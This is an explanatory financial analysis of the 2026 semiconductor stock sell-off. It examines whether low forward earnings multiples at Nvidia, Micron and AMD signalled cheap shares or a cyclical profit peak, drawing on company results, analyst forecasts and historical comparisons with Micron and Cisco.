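SOX also fell much further than Intel could directly account for. Tom's Hardware's *Intel’s woes wipe out $1 trillion of semiconductor market cap* gives a loss of 9.14%, or 1,052.82 points, at 2:31 p.m. The index ended the day down 7.2%, slightly more than it lost on 22 October. At a weight of 3.5%, Intel's shares would have contributed only one percentage point to the fall.

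Alphabet's stock had also fallen more than 12% the day before, its worst day on record, and Amazon had just missed analysts' estimates for revenue and profit. The large cloud companies still planned to spend heavily on AI, but their cash flows were shrinking. Investors who sold AMD or Applied Materials on the 30th may have been reacting to this news at least as much as to Intel.

### AMD's results of 3 November

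AMD's first results after its shares fell in October were better than analysts expected. Revenue rose 45% to $13.38 billion and adjusted profit was $2.09 per share, compared with estimates of $13.09 billion and $1.95. These results suggest that the shares fell for some reason other than investors correctly guessing that AMD's business was getting worse.

AMD's forecast is a better test than its third-quarter results, because the quarter ended before most of the October fall. AMD expected about $17 billion of revenue in the fourth quarter, 27% more than in the third and 66% more than a year earlier. That was also more than the market expected, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). AMD predicted that its revenue would grow more than 80% in 2027 and that its server processor revenue would double. Su said that AMD had secured the wafers, memory and other parts it needed, which set it apart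 from Intel.

The figures for each business do contain some bad news about consumer products. 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026) gives the details:

| AMD business | Revenue | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Data center | $8.55 billion | +97% |
| PC chips | $2.95 billion | +7% |
| Gaming | $0.77 billion | −40% |
| Embedded (chips built into other equipment) | $1.11 billion | +29% |

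AMD's operating profit from PC chips and gaming fell 34%, or about $0.3 billion, while its data center profit rose about $1.8 billion from a year earlier. AMD's PC revenue grew while Intel's shrank, so AMD was probably taking customers from Intel.

AMD's shares recovered modestly after the results, rising more than 5% in late trading. They had lost about 18% in the two sessions after Intel's report, and even with the late gain they were about 10% below their close on 29 October. Two days after the results, SOX fell 12.25%.

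The results are good evidence that AMD's sales were not about to drop, but much weaker evidence against the doubts that lowered its share price. Those doubts were mostly about whether customers would keep raising their spending after 2027, which a forecast from AMD can't settle because the customers haven't decided yet.

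## How cheap were Nvidia and the memory makers relative to expected earnings?

At the end of October 2026, SOX traded at about 16 times forward earnings, down from 28 times at its June peak. Share prices had fallen while expected profits rose, so chip stocks looked cheap by this standard measure. Micron looked even cheaper, at four to twelve times earnings, depending on which year's profit is used. Some analysts concluded that investors had overreacted. Company results up to October supported the forecasts for the next few quarters, but the lowest multiples depended on profits forecast for 2028.

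### Arya's case

On 16 October, the last day of SOX's losing streak, Bank of America chip analyst Vivek Arya put Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron at about 13 times forward earnings. Cisco traded at 10 to 20 times after the dot-com crash.

People who suspect an AI bubble often compare Nvidia with Cisco, which sold much of the equipment that carried internet traffic in the late 1990s. At its peak in 2000, Cisco traded at more than 100 times expected earnings, and it then lost more than 80% of its value. Much of that loss came from its multiple falling to an ordinary level. Shares at 13 times expected earnings can't fall that far in the same way, because an 80% loss with unchanged forecasts would leave them at 2.6 times earnings. On this view, the AI chipmakers were already valued like a company whose bubble had burst, though their profits were still growing.

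The shares looked even cheaper when compared with bonds. At 13 times expected earnings, $100 of shares represented about $7.70 of expected annual profit. A ten-year Treasury bond paid $5.09 a year per $100 on the same day, and its payments don't grow.

The Cisco comparison has two weaknesses. The range is wide, so shares at 13 times earnings could lose 23% or gain 54% without leaving it. Also, Cisco's profits had already collapsed when its multiple was that low, while the AI chipmakers' profits were at a record.

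The figure of 13 is also probably an average of the three companies. Micron closed at $878.84 on 16 October, so a multiple of 13 for Micron alone would mean that analysts expected about $68 of profit per share. But Micron had just earned more than $75 per share and was forecasting much more, so its own multiple was probably closer to 5 or 6. If 13 is a simple average, Nvidia and Broadcom must have traded at about 17 times forward earnings, which is still low for companies growing so fast but not near the bottom of Cisco's range.

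### Why Arya expected the profits to arrive

In July, when Nvidia's shares were up about 3% for the year and SOX was up more than 80%, Arya gave most of his reasons for trusting Nvidia's profit forecasts. InvestingLive's *Nvidia is too cheap versus chip peers, Bank of America argues* (2026) summarizes them.

Investors worried that expensive high-bandwidth memory would reduce Nvidia's gross margin. Arya thought Nvidia could charge enough for Rubin, its next generation of AI systems, to cover the extra cost and keep the margin in the mid-70s. The next results supported this view. Nvidia's gross margin was 75.0% in the quarter to July, and the company forecast 74.0% for the following quarter.

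Another worry was that the hyperscalers would replace Nvidia's processors with chips of their own, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Arya expected Nvidia to keep 65% to 70% of the hyperscalers' spending on AI infrastructure. He said TPUs had existed for over a decade, during which Nvidia's revenue from AI and graphics processors had grown 700-fold. But Google used TPUs mainly for its own services for most of that time, and competition from them could grow quickly if Google sold them more widely.

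Arya also counted Nvidia's roughly $119 billion of supply commitments as an advantage. They give Nvidia priority for scarce parts, including memory. But if demand fell, Nvidia would still owe its suppliers for parts it no longer needed.

The expected earnings depend on customers' budgets, and Bank of America was optimistic about those. It estimated cloud infrastructure spending at about $510 billion in 2025 and roughly $1 trillion in 2026, and considered a further 37% increase possible in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of America Sees Cloud Spending Near $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). The bank cited heavier use of AI and the spread of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

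Even in this forecast, the annual increase in spending would shrink from $490 billion in 2026 to $370 billion in 2027. That would probably hurt equipment makers most.

### Rasgon's note of 2 November

Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein reached a similar conclusion after the October fall, calling the decline in multiples perhaps the clearest sign that investors had tired of AI stocks, MarketWatch reported. He thought investors were worried about whether demand would last, what return the spending would earn, and how it would be funded.

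Rasgon based his answer on the large cloud companies' latest results. Each company had kept or raised its spending plans for 2026, although some expected to spend less in the near term, and all seemed to expect spending to accelerate significantly in 2027. He preferred Nvidia and Broadcom, which he saw as the main drivers of chip stocks.

This evidence addresses the first worry better than the others. The spending plans are good evidence of demand over the next year, because the companies making them place the orders, but they don't show that the spending will be profitable. Larger plans also make the funding problem worse, and the same results showed cash flows shrinking.

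### Micron's five multiples

Micron's profits were growing so fast that its price-to-earnings multiple depended mostly on which year's earnings were used. It earned an adjusted $4.78 per share in the quarter to November 2025, according to Micron (2025), and $12.20 in the next quarter, according to Micron's *Record results and outlook reflect strategic value of memory in AI era* (2026). Micron (2026) reported $25.11 for the spring quarter. It earned $33.42 in the summer quarter, above analysts' estimate of $31.35, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Micron Q4 2026 Earnings* (2026).

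The four quarters add up to $75.51. A year earlier, Micron had earned $7.59 per share over its whole fiscal year, before adjustments, according to AP's *Micron* (2025). Micron's fiscal years end around the start of September.

The table divides the same share price, $878.84 on 16 October, by five different measures of annual profit.

| Profit used | Profit per share | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025, actual | $7.59 | 116 |
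| Fiscal 2026, actual | $75.51 | 11.6 |
| Latest quarter, times four | $133.68 | 6.6 |
| Micron's forecast for the quarter to November 2026, times four | $152.60 | 5.8 |
| Analysts' estimates for fiscal 2028 | about $209 | 4.2 |

The first and last rows give opposite impressions of how cheap the same share was. None of the rows is wrong, but the last is the riskiest to rely on because it uses expected earnings for a year that had not yet begun and would end in August 2028.

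A price of 4.2 times earnings means that Micron would earn back its share price in a little over four years if it kept earning $209 per share. Few investors would sell at that price if they believed the profits would last, so the price suggests that many did not. To meet the estimate, Micron's profit would have to rise 37% above the rate it forecast for autumn 2026 and stay there for a year. Part of that year falls in 2028, when some research firms expected memory to be cheaper.

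SK Hynix sells much the same products as Micron in the same market, so its multiple should depend about as much on which year's earnings are used. Samsung is harder to judge by Micron's example, because it also makes phones and other electronics.

### Compared with other stocks and with the past

The next table lists multiples for the companies and the index. The rows use different dates and measures of profit, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

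| | Date | Price or level | Profit used | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron | 16 October | | Forward earnings | about 13 |
| Nvidia | 25 May | about $215 | Latest quarter, times four | 29 |
| Nvidia | early July | | Next twelve months | 18.7 |
| Micron | 16 October | $878.84 | Fiscal 2026, actual | 11.6 |
| Micron | 16 October | $878.84 | Fiscal 2028, estimated | 4.2 |
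| AMD | 29 October | about $566 | Latest quarter, times four | 68 |
| SOX | 22 June | 14,634.72 | Forward earnings | 28 |
| SOX | 30 October | 10,688.80 | Forward earnings | 16 |

AMD's multiple was more than twice Nvidia's on the same measure of profit, although the two figures are five months apart. The claim that chip stocks were cheap therefore fit Nvidia and Micron much better than AMD.

Nvidia was also cheap by its own standards. Its forward multiple in July was close to an 11-year low and about half its ten-year average of 36.9, according to investingLive. It was also lower than the multiples of Microsoft and Apple. But the ten-year average overstates how expensive Nvidia used to be, because its profits repeatedly came in far above forecasts. A share bought at 37 times expected earnings sometimes turned out to have cost 20 times what the company actually earned. Nvidia already sells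 more than $90 billion of products a quarter, so it has less room to beat forecasts than it did then.

The S&P 500 has averaged roughly 17 times forward earnings over the past few decades, and it was above 20 for most of 2025. SOX, at 16 times, was near that long-run average and probably below the S&P 500's multiple at the time, even though analysts expected chip profits to grow much faster. By 11 November chip stocks' multiples were at their lowest since 2022, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Semiconductor PEs at 2022 lows* (2026).

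Micron accounts for a good part of SOX's low multiple. If Micron made up 8% of the index and traded at 5.8 times expected earnings, then $8 of every $100 invested in SOX went to Micron and bought $1.38 of expected profit. If the index's multiple of 16 is its total value divided by its total expected profit, the full $100 bought $6.25 of expected profit. The other $92 therefore bought $4.87, a multiple of about 19. On these assumptions, the rest of the chip industry was not much cheaper than large companies usually are, and an investor who distrusted the memory forecasts had less reason to call the index a bargain.

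### Splitting the fall in SOX

The changes in SOX's level and in its forward multiple together show how much expected earnings changed.

| | 22 June | 30 October | October divided by June |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOX | 14,634.72 | 10,688.80 | 0.730 |
| Forward multiple | 28 | 16 | 0.571 |
| Expected earnings, in index points | 523 | 668 | 1.28 |

SOX fell 27% because its multiple of expected earnings fell 43% from 28, more than offsetting a rise of about 28% in expected earnings. The fall in the multiple alone would have taken SOX down to about 8,360, and the rise in expected earnings alone would have taken it up to about 18,700.

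The 28% rise is approximate. Both multiples are rounded to whole numbers, and rounding alone means the true rise could be anywhere from 22% to 34%. The 27% fall in SOX used here compares closing prices, as the June multiple does. MarketWatch put the fall from the June highs at 30%, perhaps because it measured from the highest price during a trading day.

Analysts raised their forecasts by less than the 28% rise in forward earnings, because the year those earnings cover moves forward with the calendar. In June it ran to about June 2027, and by the end of October it ran to October 2027. If analysts expected profits to grow 40% a year, this shift alone would raise forward earnings by about 13% over the four months, and upgraded forecasts would account for only the other half of the rise. Still, analysts were clearly not cutting their forecasts as the prices fell.

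Multiple compression does not explain why the shares fell, because it compares prices with analysts' forecasts, and investors may expect something else. For example, an investor who was always willing to pay 28 times expected earnings would have valued SOX at 10,689 in October if they expected profits 43% below the analysts' forecasts. For that investor, the shares were no cheaper than in June relative to the profits they expected. Investors may instead have believed the forecasts but demanded a higher return for the risk, though Rasgon described investors who doubted the forecasts.

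### What the companies reported

The results that came out between late August and mid-October give little sign of a downturn.

| | Period | Revenue | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Quarter to 26 July | $96.2 billion | +106% |
| Micron | June to August | $54.2 billion | +379% |
| TSMC | July to September | $46.7 billion | +41% |

Micron published its results on 30 September, a week before chip stocks began to fall. Rising memory prices had pushed its gross margin to 87%, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). Micron forecast revenue of $60 billion to $63 billion for the next quarter, above the $57 billion analysts had expected, and said it had contracts for most of the high-bandwidth memory it would make in 2027, according to *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026). It expected its gross margin to slip to about 86%.

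The contracts make Micron's forecasts safer than those of earlier memory booms. S&P Global (2026) reported that by June customers had signed agreements guaranteeing Micron at least $100 billion of revenue. Under these "take-or-pay" agreements, a customer owes the money even if it no longer wants the memory. Customers had backed them with about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay. But $100 billion is only about five months of revenue at the rate Micron forecast for the autumn. Unless Micron had signed much more since, the guarantee would protect it from a collapse but would not secure anything close to $209 of profit per share.

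Nvidia's revenue, reported on 26 August, beat analysts' expectations by about $4 billion. Nvidia (2026) forecast revenue of $108 billion for the quarter to October, assuming no sales of data center processors to China. Unusually, it also gave a forecast for the following fiscal year, which ends in January 2028. It expected sales to grow 70%, while analysts had expected 44%, according to Fortune (2026). If analysts had adopted the company's growth rate, their revenue estimates for that year would have risen 18%. A similar rise in expected profit would have lowered Nvidia's multiple on that year's earnings by 15% at the same share price.

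Nvidia's adjusted profit for the quarter was $54.0 billion, but its free cash flow was only $21.3 billion, down from $48.6 billion the quarter before. The largest reason was that customers owed Nvidia $22.3 billion more at the end of the quarter than at the start. This isn't alarming by itself, because fast-growing companies often have to wait for payment on their newest sales. But part of the profit counted in Nvidia's multiple depended on customers who had not yet paid, at a time when investors were worried about those customers' finances.

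A trailing multiple that uses Nvidia's official profit would also make the shares look too cheap, because that profit includes gains unrelated to selling chips. In the first half of its fiscal year, Nvidia recorded $23.7 billion of gains on its investments in other companies. The adjusted figures in the tables exclude these gains.

TSMC and the equipment maker ASML reported results during the losing streak. TSMC's revenue grew 41% and its gross margin was 66%, both signs of strong demand for advanced chips. ASML raised the bottom of its 2026 sales forecast from €43 billion to €44 billion and left the top at €45 billion. That raised the midpoint by about 1%, a smaller change than headlines about "raised guidance" suggested. Some customers were already asking about machines for 2029 and 2030, though such inquiries may not lead to orders. On 15 October, TSMC's shares fell 2% in Taiwan and ASML's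 were down 6.5% by the afternoon, according to McKeever.

Industry-wide sales figures came out on 3 November, too late to influence investors in October. The Semiconductor Industry Association put worldwide chip sales at $172.6 billion in September, up 146.8% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026). The monthly figure is an average of July, August and September, so the 146.8% rise is for the whole quarter.

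Sales in that quarter were $517.7 billion, up 24.1% from the previous quarter. That implies second-quarter sales of about $417 billion, 40% more than the first quarter's $298.5 billion. Growth therefore slowed from 40% to 24%, and the dollar increase shrank from about $119 billion to about $101 billion. Sales were still growing fast, but an investor looking for an early sign of a downturn could have seen the slowdown as one.

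### Ratings, price targets and incentives

Arya had been making much the same argument all year. In February his team called the fears behind an earlier sell-off "internally inconsistent", according to Lichtenberg (2026), and chip stocks went on to reach a record in June. Benzinga's *The AI Bubble That Isn't* (2026) reported that Arya described the rally as "earnings-led" in late May, when SOXX was up about 80% for the year. SOXX was about 13% lower by the end of October. Low multiples were not much help with timing, because they coincided with a large gain after February and a loss after May.

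Bank of America's price target for Nvidia in May was $350, according to *BofA's Vivek Arya Sees Nvidia at $350* (Ehsan, 2026). That was 63% above the share price at the time, about $215. In October, the bank included Nvidia, Micron and Intel in a list of six likely winners from cloud spending. A week later, Intel's shares fell 29% in one day.

The sharpest dissent came from Tristan Guerra of the investment bank Baird, who by 11 November had cut his price target for Nvidia from $500 to $200. He objected to how the company was run, particularly its exports to China, and wanted its chief executive to step down. His objection is not direct evidence that profit forecasts were too high. Sebastian Raedler's warning about investment booms, which came from Arya's own bank, is closer to a rebuttal of Arya.

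An analyst's "Buy" rating carries little information, because analysts typically give one to more than half of large US companies and a "Sell" about one time in twenty. Bank of America kept its Buy ratings on Nvidia, Micron and the equipment maker Lam Research when it removed them from its list of favorite US stocks around 10 November, according to *BofA removes Nvidia, Micron from top stock list* (Mullick, 2026). The bank gave no public reason for the removal.

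Banks also earn fees when the companies their analysts cover sell shares, borrow money or buy competitors. The AI boom has made this business unusually large. In August, Nvidia named Goldman Sachs as one of six partners in a plan to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. These interests are a reason to give more weight to signed contracts and reported sales than to a price target. They don't make a forecast false, since rules separate analysts from the bankers who arrange such deals, and an analyst who is often wrong loses influence with investors.

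## Is a low multiple a good sign when profits are at a peak?

A low forward multiple is weak evidence that a chip stock is cheap, because it can also mean that investors expect profits to fall. Micron's share price in mid-October made sense even if its profits later fell by more than half. Nvidia's price was harder to justify if its profits fell that much. Chip stocks lost another 11.7% in November, but much of that month's news concerned politics and Nvidia's management and gave little evidence of whether the profit forecasts were too high.

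### Why the multiple can be lowest near the top

A company is cyclical if its profits rise and fall with the balance of supply and demand in its industry. Near the top of a cycle, profits are at a record and analysts tend to forecast that they will stay high. Investors who remember the last downturn start selling before analysts lower their forecasts, so the share price falls while expected earnings don't.

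Suppose a share costs $100 and analysts expect $10 of profit per share, a multiple of 10. Investors get nervous and the price drops to $60, so the multiple is 6 and the share looks like a bargain. Six months later the analysts cut their estimate to $3. Anyone who bought at $60 paid 20 times the coming year's profit.

The reverse happens at the bottom of the cycle, when the multiple looks very high because profits have nearly vanished but are about to recover. The financial analyst Nicholas Molodovsky described this pattern in 1953. Because of it, some investors treat a low multiple at a cyclical company as a reason to sell.

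### A company worth 4.2 times its earnings

A very low multiple can be a fair price even if everyone agrees about future profits. Suppose a company will earn $200 a share for two years and $60 a year after that. Shareholders receive all the profit at the end of each year and want a 10% annual return.

- The first $200 is worth 200 / 1.1, or $182 today.
- The second is worth 200 / 1.1², or $165.
- Earning $60 a year forever is worth 60 / 0.1, or $600, at the end of the second year. That is $496 today.

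The total is $843, or 4.2 times current earnings. A buyer at that price gets the 10% return and no bargain.

The share price then falls as expected, to $727 after one year and $600 after two. The shareholder still earns 10% a year, because the two payments of $200 make up for the lower price. Over the same two years, the multiple of next year's profit rises from 4.2 to 10, which makes the share look more expensive even though its price has fallen.

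Well over half of the value comes from the $60 a year, which is beyond the period most analysts forecast in detail. Only that number changes in the table.

| Profit per share from the third year on | Value today | Multiple of current profit |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $512 | 2.6 |
| $40 | $678 | 3.4 |
| $60 | $843 | 4.2 |
| $80 | $1,008 | 5.0 |
| $100 | $1,174 | 5.9 |
| $200 | $2,000 | 10.0 |

At a required return of 10%, a company whose annual profit never changes is worth ten times that profit. A lower multiple means buyers expect profit to fall or want a higher return, and a higher multiple means they expect it to grow.

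The example resembles Micron, which closed at $878.84 on 16 October, when analysts expected about $209 of profit per share in fiscal 2028. If Micron earned $200 a share for two years, a buyer at that price needed it to earn about $64 a share each year afterwards. That is less than the $75.51 it had just earned, so the price already allowed for a steep fall in profit. But $64 is more than eight times what Micron earned per share in fiscal 2025. Whether the shares were cheap depended on which of those two years was closer to normal.

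Micron's shareholders would receive less than the full profit in the example, because memory makers have to spend much of their profit on new factories and machines. But the example also assumes that profit stops growing for good after the boom, which is too pessimistic.

### Micron in 2018 and 2022

Micron's last two peaks show how quickly its profits can disappear. The profits below are adjusted figures from its annual results, and the share prices are approximate.

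| | 2018 peak | 2022 peak |
|---|---|---|
| Share price at the peak | $62 (late May 2018) | $96 (early January 2022) |
| Profit per share that fiscal year | $11.95 | $8.35 |
| Multiple of that profit | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| Profit per share one year later | $6.35 | loss of $4.45 |
| Profit per share two years later | $2.83 | $1.30 |
| Lowest share price that year | about $30 | about $50 |

At the 2018 peak, Micron's shares cost 5.2 times that year's profit but 22 times the profit of two years later. They had already lost about a quarter of their value by the time Micron reported its record quarter that September, so investors who waited for bad results sold late.

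In 2022 the multiple at the peak was more than twice as high, and profit fell further. A low multiple was therefore not a reliable warning sign.

A low multiple at a profit peak hasn't always been a bad sign. In December 2018, Micron's shares cost only 2.5 times the past year's profit. Profit then fell by three quarters over two years, as pessimists had expected, yet the shares rose about 70% in 2019 because the $30 price already reflected the downturn. The multiple was also low in May 2018, but the shares were a bad purchase then because their price was too high relative to the profit Micron would earn in an average year.

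By that standard, the low multiples of October 2026 are hard to judge. The $64 a share that a buyer needed each year is more than five times what Micron earned per share in 2018, its best year before the AI boom. For Micron to keep earning that much, memory would have to remain far more profitable than it has ever been outside a shortage.

### Cisco after 2000

The fall in Cisco's share price, which Arya used as a comparison, came mostly from a lower multiple rather than lower profit, as Arya's argument implies. Adjusted profit fell by about a quarter, from 53 cents a share in fiscal 2000 to 41 cents in 2001 and 39 cents in 2002, while the share price fell almost 90%, from about $80 to under $9.

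The speed of the downturn matters more for 2026. In December 2000, Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, still expected sales to grow 30% to 50% a year. A few months later, revenue fell 30% in a single quarter, and analysts had to cut estimates that had assumed rapid growth. Many of Cisco's customers were young telecom companies that relied on borrowed money, and they stopped ordering when lenders stopped lending.

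Cisco had also committed to buy large amounts of scarce parts to meet demand. When demand fell sharply, it wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory. Under standard accounting, it lost about $1 billion that year, after earning $2.7 billion the year before.

### How good are forecasts two years ahead?

Research on analysts' forecasts gives some reason to distrust the 2028 estimates in particular. *Valuing Cyclical Companies* (2000), by Marco de Heer and Timothy Koller of the consultancy McKinsey, compared forecasts with actual profits at 36 cyclical American companies between 1985 and 1997. The forecasts mostly rose and missed the ups and downs in actual profits.

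Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues (2012) found that analysts' profit forecasts for the coming year were usually more accurate than assuming that profit would stay the same, but that this advantage largely disappeared for forecasts two or three years ahead.

The $209 forecast for fiscal 2028 therefore deserves much less weight than the forecast for the next quarter. Forecasts are not always too high, since Nvidia and Micron have both beaten theirs.

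### Four replies

Optimists argue that this cycle is different because customers have signed long contracts. In the worked example, if contracts prolonged the boom by a year, the third year would be at $200 instead of $60. That would raise the value of the share by a modest 12% or so, from $843 to $948.

Long-term contracts have failed to prevent a fall in revenue before. In 2021 Micron said long-term agreements covered more than three quarters of its revenue. Those agreements mostly fixed volumes and left prices open, and revenue fell by half in fiscal 2023. The take-or-pay agreements of 2026 are stronger because customers have put down cash deposits, but they covered only a few months' revenue at current rates.

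Full factories are weaker evidence that high profits will last. They show that profits are fairly safe for the next few quarters, because customers are waiting for chips. But factories are full at every peak, which is why profits are so high then.

A slump in consumer spending should do less harm than it used to, because data centers now buy much of the memory that once went into phones and PCs. But cloud companies cut back too, and they helped cause the downturn that began in late 2018 by reducing their orders after stockpiling memory. A few hyperscalers can also change their plans together much faster than a billion phone buyers can.

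The best argument for treating a low multiple as a good sign applies only to Nvidia. A customer can replace one company's memory with another's, but switching from Nvidia's AI processors to another company's means rewriting and retesting software. Nvidia also has no factories to keep running. Its adjusted profit per share fell 13% in fiscal 2020 and 25% in fiscal 2023, its last two downturns, while Micron's fell 76% after 2018 and turned into a loss in 2023. But Nvidia was much smaller then and depended less on a few very large buyers.

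### The fall of 5 November

SOX fell 12.25% on Thursday 5 November, from 10,268.65 to 9,011.14, according to Nasdaq closing levels cited in EconoTimes' report on chip sales. EconoTimes' *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Outpaces U.S. Stocks With 6.8% Gain* (2026) put that day's fall at 11.48%, which is too low given those closing levels. SOXX also lost 12.25%, by coincidence, but over the whole of November.

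The fall was the index's second-largest in one day on record, according to *Tech Stocks Just Had Their Worst Day Since 2020* (Ehsan, 2026). Nvidia lost 9.26% and several large chipmakers lost about 17%. No company had announced anything that could explain the fall. Analysts blamed the Democrats' recent win in the midterm elections, which made investors fear that newly elected officials would restrict data center construction. The bank UBS estimated that construction pauses threatened about 30% of the US data center capacity expected to open in 2028.

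That explanation concerns the later profits on which the worked example depends. If the $60 a year in the example fell to $48, the share would lose 12% of its value, even if its expected profit for the next two years hadn't changed. A reasonable investor could therefore sell on such news without disputing any published estimate.

Still, the election result was known before Thursday, and technology stocks had risen after it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tech Stocks Give Back Post-Election Gains as Chipmakers Fall* (2026). No hyperscaler had cut its spending plans. By 13 November SOX had regained about 90% of the points it lost on Thursday, which makes it hard to believe that investors had learned anything lasting about 2028.

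### Nvidia's results

On 17 November, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier and 7% above its own forecast, and adjusted profit of $2.68 per share. It also raised its forecast for revenue growth in the fiscal year ending January 2028 from 70% to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia expected revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, a rise of 12%, but that quarter has an extra week. Revenue per week, which is a clearer comparison, would therefore rise by less than 12%.

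| | Quarter to October (13 weeks) | Forecast for next quarter (14 weeks) | Change per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $115.8 billion | $130 billion | +4% |
| Gross margin | 74.8% | 71% to 72% | |
| Operating profit | $77.5 billion | about $82 billion | −2% |

The forecast operating profit is based on the middle of the margin range and about $11 billion of operating expenses. On these figures, Nvidia expected slightly less operating profit per week than in the previous quarter. It usually beats its forecasts, and if it beat this one by 7% as well, weekly operating profit would rise about 6%, still much less than the 22% growth in the October quarter.

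The lower margin forecast weakens one of Arya's reasons for optimism, which was that the margin would stay in the mid-70s percent. But the forecast covers only one quarter, and margins often dip when a company starts producing a new system, as Nvidia was doing with Vera Rubin.

Nvidia's supply commitments are also reminiscent of Cisco. They rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, and the new total is more than 13 times Nvidia's cost of goods sold in the October quarter. The commitments presumably cover several years, and Nvidia needs them if sales grow 75%.

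More than half of the annual increase in Nvidia's data center revenue came from sales to AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses, which nearly tripled to $47.5 billion. This group includes neoclouds such as CoreWeave, and investors had worried in October about whether they could keep borrowing.

Nvidia's share price fell 25.45% in November, to $152.55. Its latest quarterly profit, multiplied by four, rose from about $8.90 per share at the end of October to $10.72 a month later, so its multiple on that measure fell from 23 to 14.

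A multiple of fourteen is low for Nvidia, but it is above the ten that would be fair for a company with flat profits in the worked example. Suppose Nvidia's profit rose 75% from its latest rate and stayed there for two years. To justify a price of $152.55, Nvidia would have to earn about $14.50 a share every year after that, about a third more than its latest rate. So even after a much larger fall, Nvidia's price would make sense only if its profits grew and stayed higher. Micron's October price made sense even if its profits collapsed after the boom, although Micron is probably the riskier business.

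### Huang's resignation and the late-November swing

Much of Nvidia's fall was due to Jensen Huang's resignation as chief executive on 12 November, after 33 years, and had little to do with chips. The finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as shares tumble on succession fears* (Almazora, 2026) reported that Bernstein halved its price target for the shares. Ten days earlier, Bernstein's Stacy Rasgon had named Nvidia as one of his two preferred chip stocks. Bank of America had dropped Nvidia and Micron from its US 1 list of favorite stocks two days before the resignation, though it still rated both a Buy.

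On Friday 20 November Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, was examining possible accounting problems at Nvidia. Nvidia's shares closed 14% lower at $125.53, ending their worst week since the 2008 financial crisis (Ma, 2026, *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*). An inquiry isn't evidence of wrongdoing, and many end without action.

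Other chip stocks fell almost as much. Micron lost 13.89%, AMD 13.25% and Broadcom 12.9%, according to Huxiu's *美股崩了，英伟达暴跌超14%* (2026). Huxiu also blamed doubts about the returns on AI spending and fears of higher interest rates. It judged that investors were paying less for AI companies' prospects, but that the companies' businesses had not clearly worsened.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November, and SOX rose 14.03% in one day and fell 7.88% the next. *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that a gain of at least 10% followed by a loss of at least 7% has happened only three times since 1994.

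| Date | SOX close | Change on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Fri 30 October | 10,688.80 | |
| Thu 5 November | 9,011.14 | −12.25% |
| Fri 13 November | 10,146.32 | |
| Fri 20 November | about 8,409 | −10.73% |
| Mon 23 November | about 9,588 | +14.03% |
| Tue 24 November | 8,832.50 | −7.88% |
| Mon 30 November | 9,438.71 | +2.74% |
| Thu 3 December | 10,002.29 | +3.90% |
| Fri 4 December | 9,362.48 | −6.40% |

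Nvidia makes up roughly an eighth of SOX. Even a 30% jump in its shares on the 23rd would have raised the index by only about four percentage points, so most of the gain came from other companies. Who runs Nvidia has very little effect on the price of memory or the demand for Intel's processors. Prices that move this much on such news are a poor guide to what those companies will earn in 2028.

SOX fell 11.70% in November, after losing 15.36% in October. Ehsan noted that the index had not lost more than 10% in two consecutive months since 2008. The losses were uneven. Broadcom, which sells AI chips to some of the same customers as Nvidia, lost only 0.55%. If investors had simply decided that AI spending was about to collapse, Broadcom should have done much worse. Marvell lost 26.21%, but it had just agreed to buy another company with its own shares, which often makes a buyer's share price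 fall.

Expected earnings for the industry seem to have changed little in the first half of November. SOX traded at 16 times forward earnings on 30 October, and the fund that tracks it traded at 15.17 times in mid-November. The index fell about 5% between the end of October and 13 November, so the lower multiple accounts for nearly all of the fall in price. However, the two multiples come from different sources and may not use the same earnings estimates.

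### The fall of 4 December

SOX closed above 10,000 on 3 December and lost 6.40% the next day. *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) pointed to a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below the company's internal target.

This was more relevant to chip profits than most of November's news. AI companies pay for computing power with their revenue or investors' money, and if their revenue stops growing, they have to rely more on investors. Two months is a short period, and this was only one company, whose customers may have gone to competitors that also rent Nvidia's processors. But if several AI companies stopped growing, the forecasts for 2028 would be in serious doubt.

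Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% that day, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). The company had told the SEC that it couldn't file its full quarterly report by the deadline, for the first time since 2006. It disclosed a "material weakness" in its internal controls, meaning they might miss a significant error in its accounts. Nvidia said that senior managers had set a poor example and hadn't reported their relationships as company policy required. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, adds that the earlier approval of those controls by Nvidia's auditor, PwC, no longer holds.

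A weakness in controls doesn't mean that the reported profits are wrong, but it gave investors a reason to wonder about Nvidia's profits. Any doubt about profits also applies to the multiple, which is the price divided by the profit. Nvidia expected to file the report by 9 December.

### What would show that the shares were not cheap?

SOX fell another 16% between 16 October, when Arya put the three AI chipmakers at about 13 times forward earnings, and 4 December. This doesn't show that Arya was wrong. A share is cheap if it costs less than its future profits are worth, and a later fall in its price doesn't change those profits. If the forecasts are right, the lower price makes the share even cheaper.

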